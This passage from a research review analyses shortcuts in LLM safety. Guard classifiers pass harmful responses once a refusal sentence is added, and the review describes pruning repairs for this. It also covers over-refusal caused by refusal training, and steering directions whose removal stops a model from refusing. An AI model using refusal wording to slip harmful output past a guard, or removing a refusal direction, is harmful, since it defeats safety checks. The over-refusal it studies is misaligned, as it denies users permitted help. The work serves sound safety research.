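One possible explanation is that the guard classifies the whole response as a refusal and therefore as harmless. Feng and colleagues could check this for the five of the nine guards that also output a refusal verdict. When an added sentence changed WildGuard's harm verdict, the refusal verdict also changed from compliance to refusal in 61.6% of cases, compared with only 18.6% for Qwen3Guard 8B. In many of the remaining cases, the guard still labelled the response as compliance with a harmful request but classified it as harmless. Giving a guard model a separate refusal label,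 as Rao and colleagues recommend, evidently doesn't stop refusal wording from affecting its harm verdict.

### How much the training data explains

WildGuard and GuardReasoner, whose training data has the imbalance, are among the guards with the highest failure rates, and the two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data have the lowest. This is consistent with guards learning the shortcut from their training data, but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in their underlying language model, size and training method. The two GuardReasoner models were trained on the same data, yet their failure rates differ by almost six points. A language model may also associate refusals with harmlessness before it is fine-tuned as a guard.

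Aegis 2.0 complicates the explanation further because Ghosh and colleagues also labelled refusals as safe by rule, so the link between refusal and the safe label may be just as strong as in WildGuardMix. Feng and colleagues did not count the refusals in Aegis 2.0 and point instead to the synthetic ones that Ghosh and colleagues added. The model that wrote these was told to vary its approach, for example by explaining the consequences of a harmful act, offering other help or steering the conversation to a safer topic. When harmless responses take so many forms, refusal phrases identify fewer of them, which makes the content more useful to a guard.

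This explanation is plausible, but only a controlled experiment could establish it. Researchers could train two copies of the same base model, one on WildGuardMix and one on WildGuardMix plus harmful responses that contain refusals, and compare their failure rates.

### Suppressing the shortcut without retraining

Feng and colleagues also developed a repair that leaves the guard's training data alone. It looks for the parts of the network that carry the shortcut and switches them off. The candidates are attention heads and neurons, the small units that process each position of the text separately. The procedure has four steps:

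1. The researchers collect 300 cases from WildGuardMix in which an added refusal sentence makes the guard pass a harmful response. They add 150 unmodified examples, half refusals and half compliance, to represent behaviour that the guard should keep.
2. They freeze the guard's weights and attach a gate to every attention head and neuron. A gate of 1 keeps the component's output, and a gate of 0 removes it.
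3. They train only the gates, using two complementary versions of the guard. One version contains the components with a gate of 1 and has to reproduce the guard's original output on the unmodified examples. The other contains the remaining components and has to reproduce the mistaken verdicts.
4. They permanently set the second group's contribution to zero. The repaired guard costs no more to run than the original.

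In step 3, training minimises

L = 10 · L_keep(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 · L_sparse

where M is the set of gates and 1 − M reverses each of them. The first two terms measure how badly each version reproduces its target outputs. The third penalises the number of components in the shortcut group, so that the method removes as few as possible. GuardReasoner needs a modified procedure because it writes out its reasoning first. For those models, the researchers compare two refusal sentences added to the same response, one that changes the verdict and one that doesn't.

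The method removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components in seven guards. Feng and colleagues left out the two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data because they had little to repair. On WildGuardMix's test set, the mean failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and WildGuard's rate fell from 37.72% to 2.85%. The GuardReasoner models improved least, with failure rates falling to 11.70% and 8.51%.

In all the training cases, the refusal sentence came at the start of the response, but the repair also worked when it appeared elsewhere. Mean failure rates fell by at least 70% at each of three positions, on WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails, a large collection of labelled questions and answers. The same components therefore seem to account for much of the shortcut wherever the refusal appears.

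Harm detection on unmodified responses stayed about as good overall, with a mean F1 of 74.96 compared with 75.26 before, but the balance of errors changed. Llama Guard 3 1B caught more harmful responses after the repair (77.30%, up from 64.18%), but its F1 fell slightly, which implies that its precision dropped from about 70% to 56%. A guard that flags more text will also let fewer altered responses through, so part of Llama Guard's improvement may be unrelated to the shortcut. This can't explain the result for Qwen3Guard 0.6B, whose failure rate fell from 8.87% to 0.35% although it flagged slightly fewer harmful responses. Comparing the repair with simply lowering each guard's threshold would show how much the repair adds.

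Removing neurons alone reduced WildGuard's failure rate to zero, but its unsafe recall on unmodified responses fell to 30.14%. A guard that never flagged anything would also have a failure rate of zero, so the failure rate means little without recall. Removing attention heads alone preserved recall but left the failure rate at 16.01%.

The repair changed F1 for refusal recognition by at most 2.11 points among the five guards with a refusal verdict, even though the shortcut and the recognition of real refusals both depend on refusal wording. The share of harmful responses that an added sentence caused the guards to misclassify as refusals fell from 25.27% to 7.66% on average. Feng and colleagues conclude that the shortcut and real refusal recognition are partly separable, which is consistent with evidence that assistants represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The results support only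 partial separability because the guards missed slightly more real refusals after the repair, and the training objective rewarded keeping refusal recognition intact.

### When a harmful prompt makes a safe response look harmful

A guard model often needs the user's prompt to judge a response. "Yes, that would work" is harmless in reply to a question about a cake recipe and harmful in reply to a question about poisoning someone. But harmful responses mostly follow harmful prompts, so the model can learn to label a response by its prompt rather than by what the response says.

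Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested how the prompt affects response verdicts. Their benchmark contains 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. It has three parts:

- *General* consists of examples from JailbreakBench, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, which annotators checked and edited after machine translation.
- *In-the-wild* consists of safe and harmful prompts that native speakers wrote about local topics.
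- *Content generation* consists of requests concerning things that people should not do in a particular country, with responses from GPT-4o.

In the general part, 71% of responses to harmful prompts are harmful, compared with 0.8% of responses to safe prompts. A guard could therefore classify most of these responses correctly by repeating its verdict on the prompt.

Tasawong and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 8B on the responses once with the prompt and once without it. The table covers harmful prompts that the guard classified as harmful, and gives errors as a percentage of all pairs of that kind.

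| Error on the response | With the prompt | Without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe response classified as harmful | 4% | 1% |
| Harmful response classified as safe | 16% | 26% |

The guard was more likely to label a response harmful when it was also shown a harmful prompt, whether or not the response was harmful. Tasawong and colleagues call this shortcut reasoning and argue that in single-turn exchanges the harm is usually evident from the response alone. The second row of the table counts against that argument, because the guard missed many more harmful responses when the prompt was hidden. Some of the prompt's influence is a shortcut and some is probably useful context, but the experiment can't separate the two.

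Hiding the prompt from this guard would also be a poor fix. Among the benchmark's responses to harmful prompts, nearly twice as many are harmful as safe. If the analysis used all of them, removing the prompt prevented roughly 40 false alarms but made the guard miss about 230 more harmful responses. The tradeoff would be different for an operator whose assistant refuses most harmful requests, because safe responses would be far more common.

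The guard did worst on harmful responses to safe prompts, misclassifying more than 99% of these pairs. That figure mostly reflects a labelling rule. Annotators could label content "sensitive" if it might upset some people but wasn't clearly harmful, and Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. By their published counts, both the prompt and the response were labelled sensitive in 830 of the 866 pairs in this category. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the guard handles clearly harmful answers to harmless questions, because the benchmark has very few of them.

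*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk (2026)* compared the severity of prompts and responses in 1,250 English exchanges with two production models. Responses were usually less severe than the prompts, but a small share were more severe, sometimes because the model added harmful detail that the user had not asked for. A classifier that judges a response by its prompt will wrongly flag many of the less severe responses and miss some of the more severe ones.

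A more direct test would keep the response fixed and change only the prompt. Guard models differ considerably in how much the prompt affects their verdict on the response. Lek and colleagues found that the prompt changed the verdict in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and 6% for their own model, LLaDA-Guard. Guards with separate input templates for prompts and responses largely avoided the problem.

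## What refusal training teaches a model to refuse

In refusal training, developers fine-tune an assistant on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The model then tends to refuse requests that resemble the harmful examples more than the harmless ones, and the resemblance can be in parts of the request unrelated to harm.

### The training objective

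Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α · Σᵢ loss(hᵢ, rᵢ) + (1 − α) · Σⱼ loss(bⱼ, aⱼ)

Here hᵢ is a harmful request paired with a refusal rᵢ, and bⱼ is a harmless request paired with a helpful answer aⱼ. In ordinary fine-tuning, each loss is the negative log-probability of the target response. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, with higher values putting more emphasis on safety. At α = 1 the harmless requests drop out of the sum, so a model that refused everything would have a very low loss.

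A lower α increases the penalty for refusing harmless requests, but only those in the training set. If none of these requests are about money and many of the harmful ones are about fraud, the model can fit the data as well by refusing anything to do with money as by refusing fraud.

A *refusal trigger* is a harmless part of a harmful training request that the model has learned to associate with refusing. Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pretend to be real customers. "Can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, and only the deception makes the request harmful. But the model is trained to refuse the whole request, so each training step can strengthen the link between refusing and any part of it. Unless enough harmless examples contain similar phrases, nothing in the training data weakens those links.

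*DeShortcut-Align* (2026), which studies models that reason before they answer, argues that they first learn to rely on sensitive words and also on formatting, namely the markers around chat messages. In this account, these cues lower the loss early, which leaves little training signal for learning what a harmful request is meant to achieve. But markers that surround every message can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so they should matter mainly when few of the harmless examples share the format.

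### Testing for refusal triggers

To collect triggers, Xue and colleagues gave GPT-4o the harmful requests from a safety training set. GPT-4o listed the harmless events in each request, then rewrote the request to remove only the harm. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally and securely. The researchers sent each rewritten request back to GPT-4o and extracted the triggers again if it declined to answer.

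They also had GPT-4o rephrase the triggers at three levels. Level 1 changes the wording but keeps every entity, event and action. Level 2 may drop one of these, and level 3 may drop any number. At level 3, for example, the filing-cabinet request becomes a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The table shows the percentage of these harmless requests that two models refused. The Llama 3 model was an "uncensored" version that complied with most harmful requests before it received ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Llama 2 received a variant of that fine-tuning meant to make refusals depend less on a response's first few words. "Mixed" means training with α = 0.2.

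| Test requests | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, harmful data only | Llama 3, mixed | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, harmful data only | Llama 2, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 3.63 | 100.00 | 71.37 | 22.18 | 94.73 | 66.94 |
| Level 1 | 3.23 | 100.00 | 70.56 | 16.63 | 94.35 | 66.13 |
| Level 2 | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 | 14.86 | 91.97 | 62.25 |
| Level 3 | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 | 3.21 | 61.85 | 31.73 |

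When trained on harmful data alone (α = 1), the Llama 3 model refused nearly everything, as expected, so that result is weak evidence for triggers in particular. The results with mixed data are more informative, because the refusal rate fell from 71.37% to 45.38% as the requests became less similar to the harmful originals.

Some of the decline may occur because the more distant requests are milder. Even before this training, Llama 2 refused 22.18% of the triggers but only 3.21% of the level 3 requests. Relative to the rates before training, mixed data raised Llama 3's refusals by 68, 67, 61 and 43 percentage points for the triggers and levels 1, 2 and 3, and Llama 2's by 45, 50, 47 and 29. New wording alone made almost no difference, and the large drop came only when the rewrite could discard several elements of the request. For many of these triggers, the models seem to have associated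 refusal with the topic of the harmless parts more than with their exact words.

Xue and colleagues also examined the activations of Llama 2 after training it on harmful data alone. They compared prompts by the cosine similarity of their last-token activations, averaged over the layers from the 15th onwards. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each harmless question in Koala, a general collection of user prompts, they found the 5 to 20 most similar triggers. The questions the model refused were more similar to their most similar triggers than the questions it answered were to theirs.

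They call this clear evidence that refusal spreads from the triggers, but there is another explanation. Activations at the last token of a prompt help determine how the response begins, and this model refused 94.73% of the triggers. Two prompts it is about to refuse may have similar activations just because both responses will begin with a refusal, whatever the prompts' content. A better test would measure similarity before training and check whether it predicts which questions the model later refuses.

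### Training on trigger-matched examples

If over-refusal comes from missing counterexamples, developers can add them to the training data. Xue and colleagues built 248 harmless training examples from the triggers and used them in place of about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions with answers. The table shows results for two uncensored models. The first five rows give the percentage of harmless requests refused, and the last three give the percentage of harmful requests not refused.

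| Benchmark | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, generic | Llama 3, matched | Qwen2.5, before | Qwen2.5, generic | Qwen2.5, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (general prompts) | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 | 3.33 | 43.33 | 15 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | 10 | 96 | 56 | 6 | 90 | 75 |
| GSM-8K (school maths) | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 | 0 | 30.4 | 0 |
| SQL-1K (database code) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 | 0 | 74.1 | 0.8 |
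| OR-Bench, hard prompts | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 | 10.39 | 99.55 | 51.55 |
| SorryBench | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 | 90.67 | 0.45 | 4.85 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful part | 80 | 0 | 3 | 78 | 0 | 1 |
| HEx-PHI | 84.55 | 0 | 2.12 | 87.88 | 0.3 | 3.64 |

The matched examples reduced refusals on every harmless benchmark, with the largest drop on GSM-8K, where the Llama 3 model's refusal rate fell from 95.75% to 0.99%. They also raised the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests on SorryBench from 1.36% to 7.95%, which was still far below its rate before training.

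Xue and colleagues' method brought refusals below the level of the untrained model in only two of 20 comparisons, contrary to what they write. After training, Llama 3 refused more on all five harmless benchmarks, and Qwen2.5 refused more on four and tied at zero on GSM-8K. The other comparisons used Llama 2 and reinforcement learning, in which a rule-based reward replaces the target responses. Their summary average is also unreliable, because they report it as 89.95 for the untrained Llama 3 model in one place and 70.72 in another, from identical results.

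The generic data may also be an unusually weak point of comparison. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained a standard Llama 3 base model on a similar mixture of 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. Their model refused 41% of the OR-Bench prompts, whereas Xue and colleagues' model refused 99.85% with generic data and 59.21% with matched data. The two experiments used different starting models and refusal data, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that generic data need not lead to so many refusals.

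Xue and colleagues suggest that matched data helps most with maths and code because words such as "drop" and "execute" sound risky but are ordinary in database work. That may explain the results on SQL-1K, but arithmetic problems rarely contain such words. After ordinary fine-tuning on generic data, Llama 3 refused 95.75% of school maths problems. When the researchers used reinforcement learning with the same model and data, it refused none. The maths refusals may therefore have more to do with how they fine-tuned the model than with trigger words.

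A smaller experiment gives better evidence for matching because it varied only how closely the harmless examples resembled the triggers. The Llama 3 model refused 21.11% of Koala prompts with examples based on the original triggers, 54.56% with level 2 rephrasings, and 60.34% with level 3 rephrasings, the last being about as many as with 22,000 Alpaca examples. But it also complied with more harmful requests on SorryBench with the original triggers (7.95%) than with level 2 (3.46%) or level 3 (4.23%) rephrasings. Harmless examples that closely resemble harmful requests evidently weaken some correct refusals as well as mistaken ones.

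Xue and colleagues measured all these rates by keyword, counting a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method agreed poorly with human labels when Rao and colleagues tried it. A reply that lectures the user without using a listed phrase is counted as answering a harmless question or complying with a harmful one. The GSM-8K figures also don't show how many of the model's answers were correct.

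### The refusal sentence and the reason for refusing

The responses in the training data affect over-refusal too. A typical refusal opens with a stock sentence and then explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, call these parts the *refusal statement* and the *rationale*. They fine-tuned four base models (language models not yet trained as assistants) on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the refusals between runs.

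The table shows what percentage of harmless prompts containing alarming words each model answered. The prompts come from XSTest and a similar collection, OKTest.

| Base model | Statement only | Statement and rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 40 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 55 | 52 | 76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 48 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 47 | 71 |

All four models answered the most prompts when the training refusals consisted of a rationale alone. They still declined harmful requests, but without an apology. When Kim and Kim asked the Llama model trained this way how to blow up a house, it replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous. When they asked how to blow up a balloon, it gave instructions. The version trained on both statements and rationales began both replies with the same kind of apology.

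Kim and Kim judged the replies by content because a keyword list would miss refusals that contain no refusal phrase. They used a language model as the judge and instructed it to count *pseudo-compliance* as refusal. A pseudo-compliant reply sounds helpful but withholds what the user asked for. To check the judge, human evaluators labelled 550 of the Llama model's replies to harmless prompts. The Llama model complied with 58% of the OKTest prompts according to the human labels, 60% according to the strict judge and 68% according to WildGuard, so looser methods can make over-refusal look rarer than it is.

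Rationale-only training appears to make the models slightly less safe, but the size of the effect is hard to determine. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests, the Llama model complied with 6% of requests after rationale-only training and 2% after training on both parts. For the Mistral model, the rates were 6% and 0%. When GPT-5.1 judged the same comparison, the rates after rationale-only training were only 2% for Llama and 0% for Mistral. On four benchmarks of harmful requests, some phrased as jailbreaks, rationale-only training did about as well as training on both parts.

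Rationales are longer than refusal statements, and length alone might have explained the difference. Kim and Kim therefore cut each rationale to its first sentence, making it about as long as a typical refusal statement. Models trained on these short rationales still answered many more harmless prompts than models trained on refusal statements. Naming the forbidden act also helped. With rationales stating, for instance, that counterfeiting money is illegal, the Llama model answered 75% of the harmless prompts, compared with 63% when the rationales referred only to "this kind of behavior".

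Much of the harm seems to come from repetition. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the Llama model's rate fell from 65% to 45%, close to the 40% it reached with real refusal statements. The rate was 55% when they replaced the original boilerplate with 15 different refusal statements, so a polite phrase unrelated to safety did more damage than varied refusals.

One plausible explanation is that the prefix appeared only in responses to harmful requests. The model could learn to produce it whenever a prompt contained suspicious words, and after the prefix, the usual continuation was a rationale for refusing. Consistent with this, when Kim and Kim moved the refusal statement from the beginning of the response to the middle or the end, the Llama model answered 55% or 56% of the harmless prompts instead of 40%. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found in *Base Models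 Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) that the opening tokens of a response also shift refusal rates in base models.

Kim and Kim tested whether a refusal statement can tie refusal to a particular word. They chose five words that often occur in harmful requests and trained a separate model for each. In each model's training data, they put a refusal statement before the rationale only in responses to the roughly 51 requests that contained the word. The other responses had only a rationale. They then asked every model 50 harmless questions about each word. The table gives the percentage answered.

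| Word in the question | No refusal statements | Statements for this word | Statements for another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80 | 70 | 80–86 |
| kill | 82 | 76 | 80–86 |
| money | 60 | 36 | 42 |
| steal | 64 | 52 | 64–70 |
| shoot | 88 | 72 | 88–90 |

Each model answered fewer questions that contained its own word, and for four of the five words the other models did about as well as before. For "money", most of the drop occurred whichever word received the refusal statements, so only six points, or three questions, are due to the word itself. The drop for "kill" is also only three questions. The individual effects are therefore uncertain, but all five go in the same direction. The requests and rationales were the same in every run, so any real difference must come from the refusal statements.

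Kim and Kim looked inside the models for the same dependence on words. They neutralised one word of a prompt at a time, measured how much the model's uncertainty about its first output token changed, and inspected the results for 79 XSTest prompts by hand. In the Llama model trained on both parts, alarming words dominated in 48 prompts, and words that carried the meaning of the request dominated in 7. After rationale-only training, the words that carried the meaning dominated in 78.

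Kim and Kim found the same ranking in models from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters and with up to 2,048 harmful training examples. The ranking also appeared without fine-tuning, when they put two example refusals in a base model's prompt. Llama-3.1-8B answered 83% of the harmless prompts when those examples contained only rationales, and 59% when refusal statements were added.

### Why refusal spreads to similar prompts

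A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a training step that makes it refuse one request can make it refuse others. Lu and colleagues analyse this effect using *gradients*. The gradient of a loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

Imagine a model with only two weights. For a harmful request, the loss for refusing has the gradient (3, 1), and for "How do I kill a Python process?" it has the gradient (2, 1). After a step of size 0.1 on the harmful request, the log-probability of refusing the harmless question rises by about

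0.1 × (3 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 0.7

which roughly doubles the probability of a refusal. A prompt with the gradient (−1, 3) would be unaffected, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. How far refusal spreads from one prompt to another therefore depends on how much their gradients overlap.

Lu and colleagues estimated this overlap in a real model, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The overlap between harmful prompts and lookalikes was high throughout refusal training, and refusal rates for the two groups rose together. In the early and middle stages of training, the model also gave refusals a probability of about 10% for ordinary prompts.

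Developers can include lookalikes in the training data with the correct answers, but over-refusal may persist. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain this with a margin m, the log-probability of refusing a lookalike minus the log-probability of answering it. A training step of size η on harmful requests changes the margin by approximately

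Δm = η · (g_refuse − g_answer) · g_harm

where g_refuse and g_answer are the gradients of the lookalike's loss with a refusal or an answer as the target, and g_harm is the average gradient of the harmful requests. Suppose that g_answer is (1, −1) in the two-weight model. The same step then raises the log-probability of answering by 0.2 and that of refusing by 0.7, so the margin moves 0.5 towards refusal.

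They found that in Llama 2, g_harm overlapped more with g_refuse than with g_answer. The gradients of different harmful requests also resembled one another, so their effects added up, while the gradients of lookalikes pointed in more varied directions. Training on correctly answered lookalikes still pushes the margin the other way, and the net effect depends on how many lookalikes there are and how strongly they push. Their fix, GOAL, removes from each lookalike's gradient the few directions that the harmful gradients share. It also trains the model to keep its activations for harmful requests separate from those for lookalikes.

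### Separating lookalikes before refusal training

Lu and colleagues try to reduce the overlap before refusal training begins. Their method, called DCR, has two stages:

1. The model sees 250 harmless lookalikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts. A *contrastive loss* compares the prompts' activations at a middle layer, pulling prompts from the same group together and pushing the two groups apart, with the strongest push for pairs that are hardest to separate. The later layers stay frozen.
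2. The model goes through ordinary refusal training on the Alpaca examples and harmful requests described above.

The loss in stage 1 acts on activations, but refusal spreads through gradients. Lu and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, making the activations less similar lowers an upper limit on the gradient overlap. They also measured a substantial drop in the overlap between harmful prompts and lookalikes after stage 1.

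The table compares DCR with ordinary refusal training and with a version that adds the XSTest lookalikes to the training data. "Safe" is the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that a Llama Guard model judged safe. The win rate is how often a language model preferred a method's responses to those of the ordinarily trained model.

| Model | Training | OR-Bench answered | Safe | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
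| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 72 | 72 | 50.0 |
| | Lookalikes added | 69 | 77 | 50.1 |
| | DCR | 83 | 81 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 34 | 95 | 50.0 |
| | Lookalikes added | 53 | 95 | 49.9 |
| | DCR | 71 | 94 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 59 | 93 | 50.0 |
| | Lookalikes added | 59 | 91 | 49.7 |
| | DCR | 85 | 91 | 46.0 |

DCR increased the share of OR-Bench prompts answered by 11 to 37 percentage points, with little change in safety for the two larger models. These results are out-of-distribution, but the method's scores of 93% to 98% on XSTest are not, because its training included XSTest prompts. Response quality fell in the larger models, and Llama-3-8B also lost five or six points on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Lu and colleagues expected some decline, since nothing in the contrastive loss preserves what the model already knows. Like Xue and colleagues, they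 detected refusals on harmless prompts with a list of phrases, so some of the prompts counted as answered may have received evasive replies.

Adding lookalikes to the ordinary training data helped only Qwen2.5-7B on this benchmark, whereas trigger-matched examples reduced over-refusal in every model that Xue and colleagues tried. Lu and colleagues mixed 250 lookalikes into 21,000 other examples, while the 248 trigger-matched examples made up all of the harmless training data. The triggers, unlike XSTest's questions, also came from the requests that the model was learning to refuse. Researchers could test whether the examples' share of the data or the source of their triggers explains the difference by adding trigger-matched examples to a large generic set and varying their share.

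## How models represent harmfulness and refusal internally

When an assistant refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, it may have processed the question as harmful, or as harmless and refused anyway. The reply can be the same in both cases, so researchers tell them apart by comparing the model's activations on requests it handled correctly with those on requests it got wrong.

### Hidden states and the difference-in-means direction

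A *hidden state* is the list of activations for one token at one layer. Each layer adds its output to the state it receives from the previous layer. In these models, attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so a state can reflect only its own token and the ones before it. The states at the end of a prompt can therefore reflect the whole prompt.

A list of numbers is also a point in space, and a property such as harmfulness may correspond to a direction in that space. The simplest way to look for one is to subtract one average from another:

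v = mean state on harmful requests − mean state on harmless requests

This v is the *difference-in-means direction*. Real states contain thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two shows how it works.

| Requests | Hidden states | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (4, 3) and (6, 5) | (5, 4) |
| Harmless, answered | (1, 0) and (1, 2) | (1, 1) |

The direction is (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3), which has a length of 5. A new request with the state (5, 1) scores (4 × 5 + 3 × 1)/5 = 4.6 along this direction. The midpoint between the two means scores 3.9, so the new request is on the harmful side. This is an activation probe whose weights come from subtracting one mean from the other instead of from training.

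Researchers can also add v to a hidden state while the model runs, which is called *steering*. In the example, adding v to the harmless mean gives the harmful mean. If steering changes the model's output, the direction influences the model's behaviour and doesn't merely correlate with it.

The model in this example refused both harmful requests and answered both harmless ones, so these four requests can't separate harmfulness from refusal. If the first number reflects harmfulness and the second reflects whether the model will refuse, v mixes the two.

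### The single-direction account

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single difference-in-means direction, measured at the end of the input, controls refusal. Removing it made models largely stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that later researchers often assumed this direction also represents harmfulness. The 2024 result doesn't establish this, because a direction that controls refusal could represent the model's judgment of whether a request is harmful, or only its tendency to refuse.

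### Two positions in the same prompt

Chat models receive a user's message with a few marker tokens around it, and the ones after the message close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input, after the closing markers. The complete request is in context at both positions. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

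The analysis has three steps:

1. At each layer and position, the researchers average the states of harmful requests that the model refused, and separately those of harmless requests that it answered. These averages are the two cluster centres.
2. They score the hidden state h of any other request by its cosine similarity to each centre:

   s = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, answered harmless)

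A state with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 has a score of 0.2, so it is closer to the refused harmful requests.
3. They average the scores of the requests the model got wrong, which are the harmful requests it accepted and the harmless requests it refused.

The third step is the informative one because it uses the only requests whose harmfulness does not match whether the model refused them. The table shows which centre each group was closer to on average.

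| Group | End of the instruction | End of the whole input |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, accepted | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless, refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The model's hidden states cluster by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, regardless of whether the model then refuses, and by refusal at the end of the whole input. In Llama 2, the clustering by refusal appears only in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring positions and found that both groups clustered by harmfulness in all three models only at the last token of the instruction.

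Some of the requests the model got wrong came from different datasets than the requests used to define the cluster centres. The refused harmless requests are XSTest questions, while the harmful requests that Zhao and colleagues print are mostly commands. Sentence form could therefore explain some of the clustering at the end of the instruction, as it can for guard models trained on WildGuardMix, but not why the same requests move to the other cluster a few tokens later.

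The difference-in-means directions from the two positions are also dissimilar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison, the average similarity to the refusal direction was 0.57 for the states of new requests that the model refused and −0.14 for the states of those it accepted.

### The inversion question

Clustering shows that a hidden state contains information about harmfulness. It doesn't show that the model uses this information. Steering can test that, but in an ordinary conversation both directions have the same effect. At the most effective layer, adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. One direction could simply be a weaker version of the other. (In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals.)

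Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. After each request, they added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. If the model treats the request as more harmful, it should answer "Certainly", but if it is only more inclined to refuse, it should answer "No".

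| Direction added to a harmless request | Ordinary conversation | With the inversion question |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Tends to refuse | Tends to change to "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Tends to refuse | Mostly stays at "No" |

For harmful requests, moving the states against the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", but moving them against the refusal direction did not. This is stronger evidence than the clusters because the researchers changed the model's internal state and saw its stated judgement change. It also makes sentence form a less likely explanation, since there is no obvious reason why the model would call a question harmful when its activations are made more like a command's.

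The comparison has some gaps. The answer would also stay at "No" if the refusal direction had no effect at all. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by reversing the direction on harmless requests, which tended to produce affirmative answers. They applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the inversion question, but applied the refusal direction to the entire input because it did almost nothing when restricted to the instruction. This is consistent with refusal forming later, but it means the two directions were never compared on the same tokens with both having an effect. They also had to vary the wording of the inversion question between models, since the smaller ones sometimes ignored it and answered the request.

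Results on the same task suggest that models represent harmfulness less uniformly across kinds of harm than they represent refusal. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different kinds of harm in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.60 to those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. When they moved the model's representations of requests in this category against its own harmfulness direction, the model called all of the requests harmless, but it called only 32% harmless when they used the direction for political campaigning. A model may have several representations of harm that lead to much the same refusal.

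Zhao and colleagues describe their paper as an "existence proof" that harmfulness can be separated from refusal, and they leave open how larger models encode the two.

### Evidence from newer models

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the inversion test with mixed results. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies. It reversed 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies at first, but none in a stricter version that matched the size of the change and included random directions as a control. The replication therefore provides causal evidence only for the Qwen model.

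In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the harmfulness direction taken from the instruction had a similarity of only 0.16 to the refusal direction taken from a later position. When Reblitz-Richardson took both directions from the end of the instruction, their similarity was 0.98, because the examples used to compute them overlapped. The similarity therefore depends on where researchers measure the directions and which requests they average, as well as on the model.

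The relationship between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two are closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and separate in the late ones, and reports a similar structure in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, a 2026 paper on a multilingual model, found that at every layer the direction separating harmful from harmless requests was nearly at right angles to the change that accompanies refusal, with a similarity of at most 0.10. The two papers define refusal differently, so their results do not necessarily conflict. *HARC* compares harmful and harmless requests at the end of the input, so harm can still contribute to its refusal direction, while *Decided Upstream, Written Late* measures the change that occurs as the model refuses.

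Information about harm also remains at the end of the input. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could distinguish ten of Aegis 2.0's harm categories using the state of the last prompt token, with a mean AUROC of 0.937. It already reached 0.903 at the first layer, so much of this information may come from vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues' result concerns which property dominates the clusters at each position, so weaker traces of the other property can remain.

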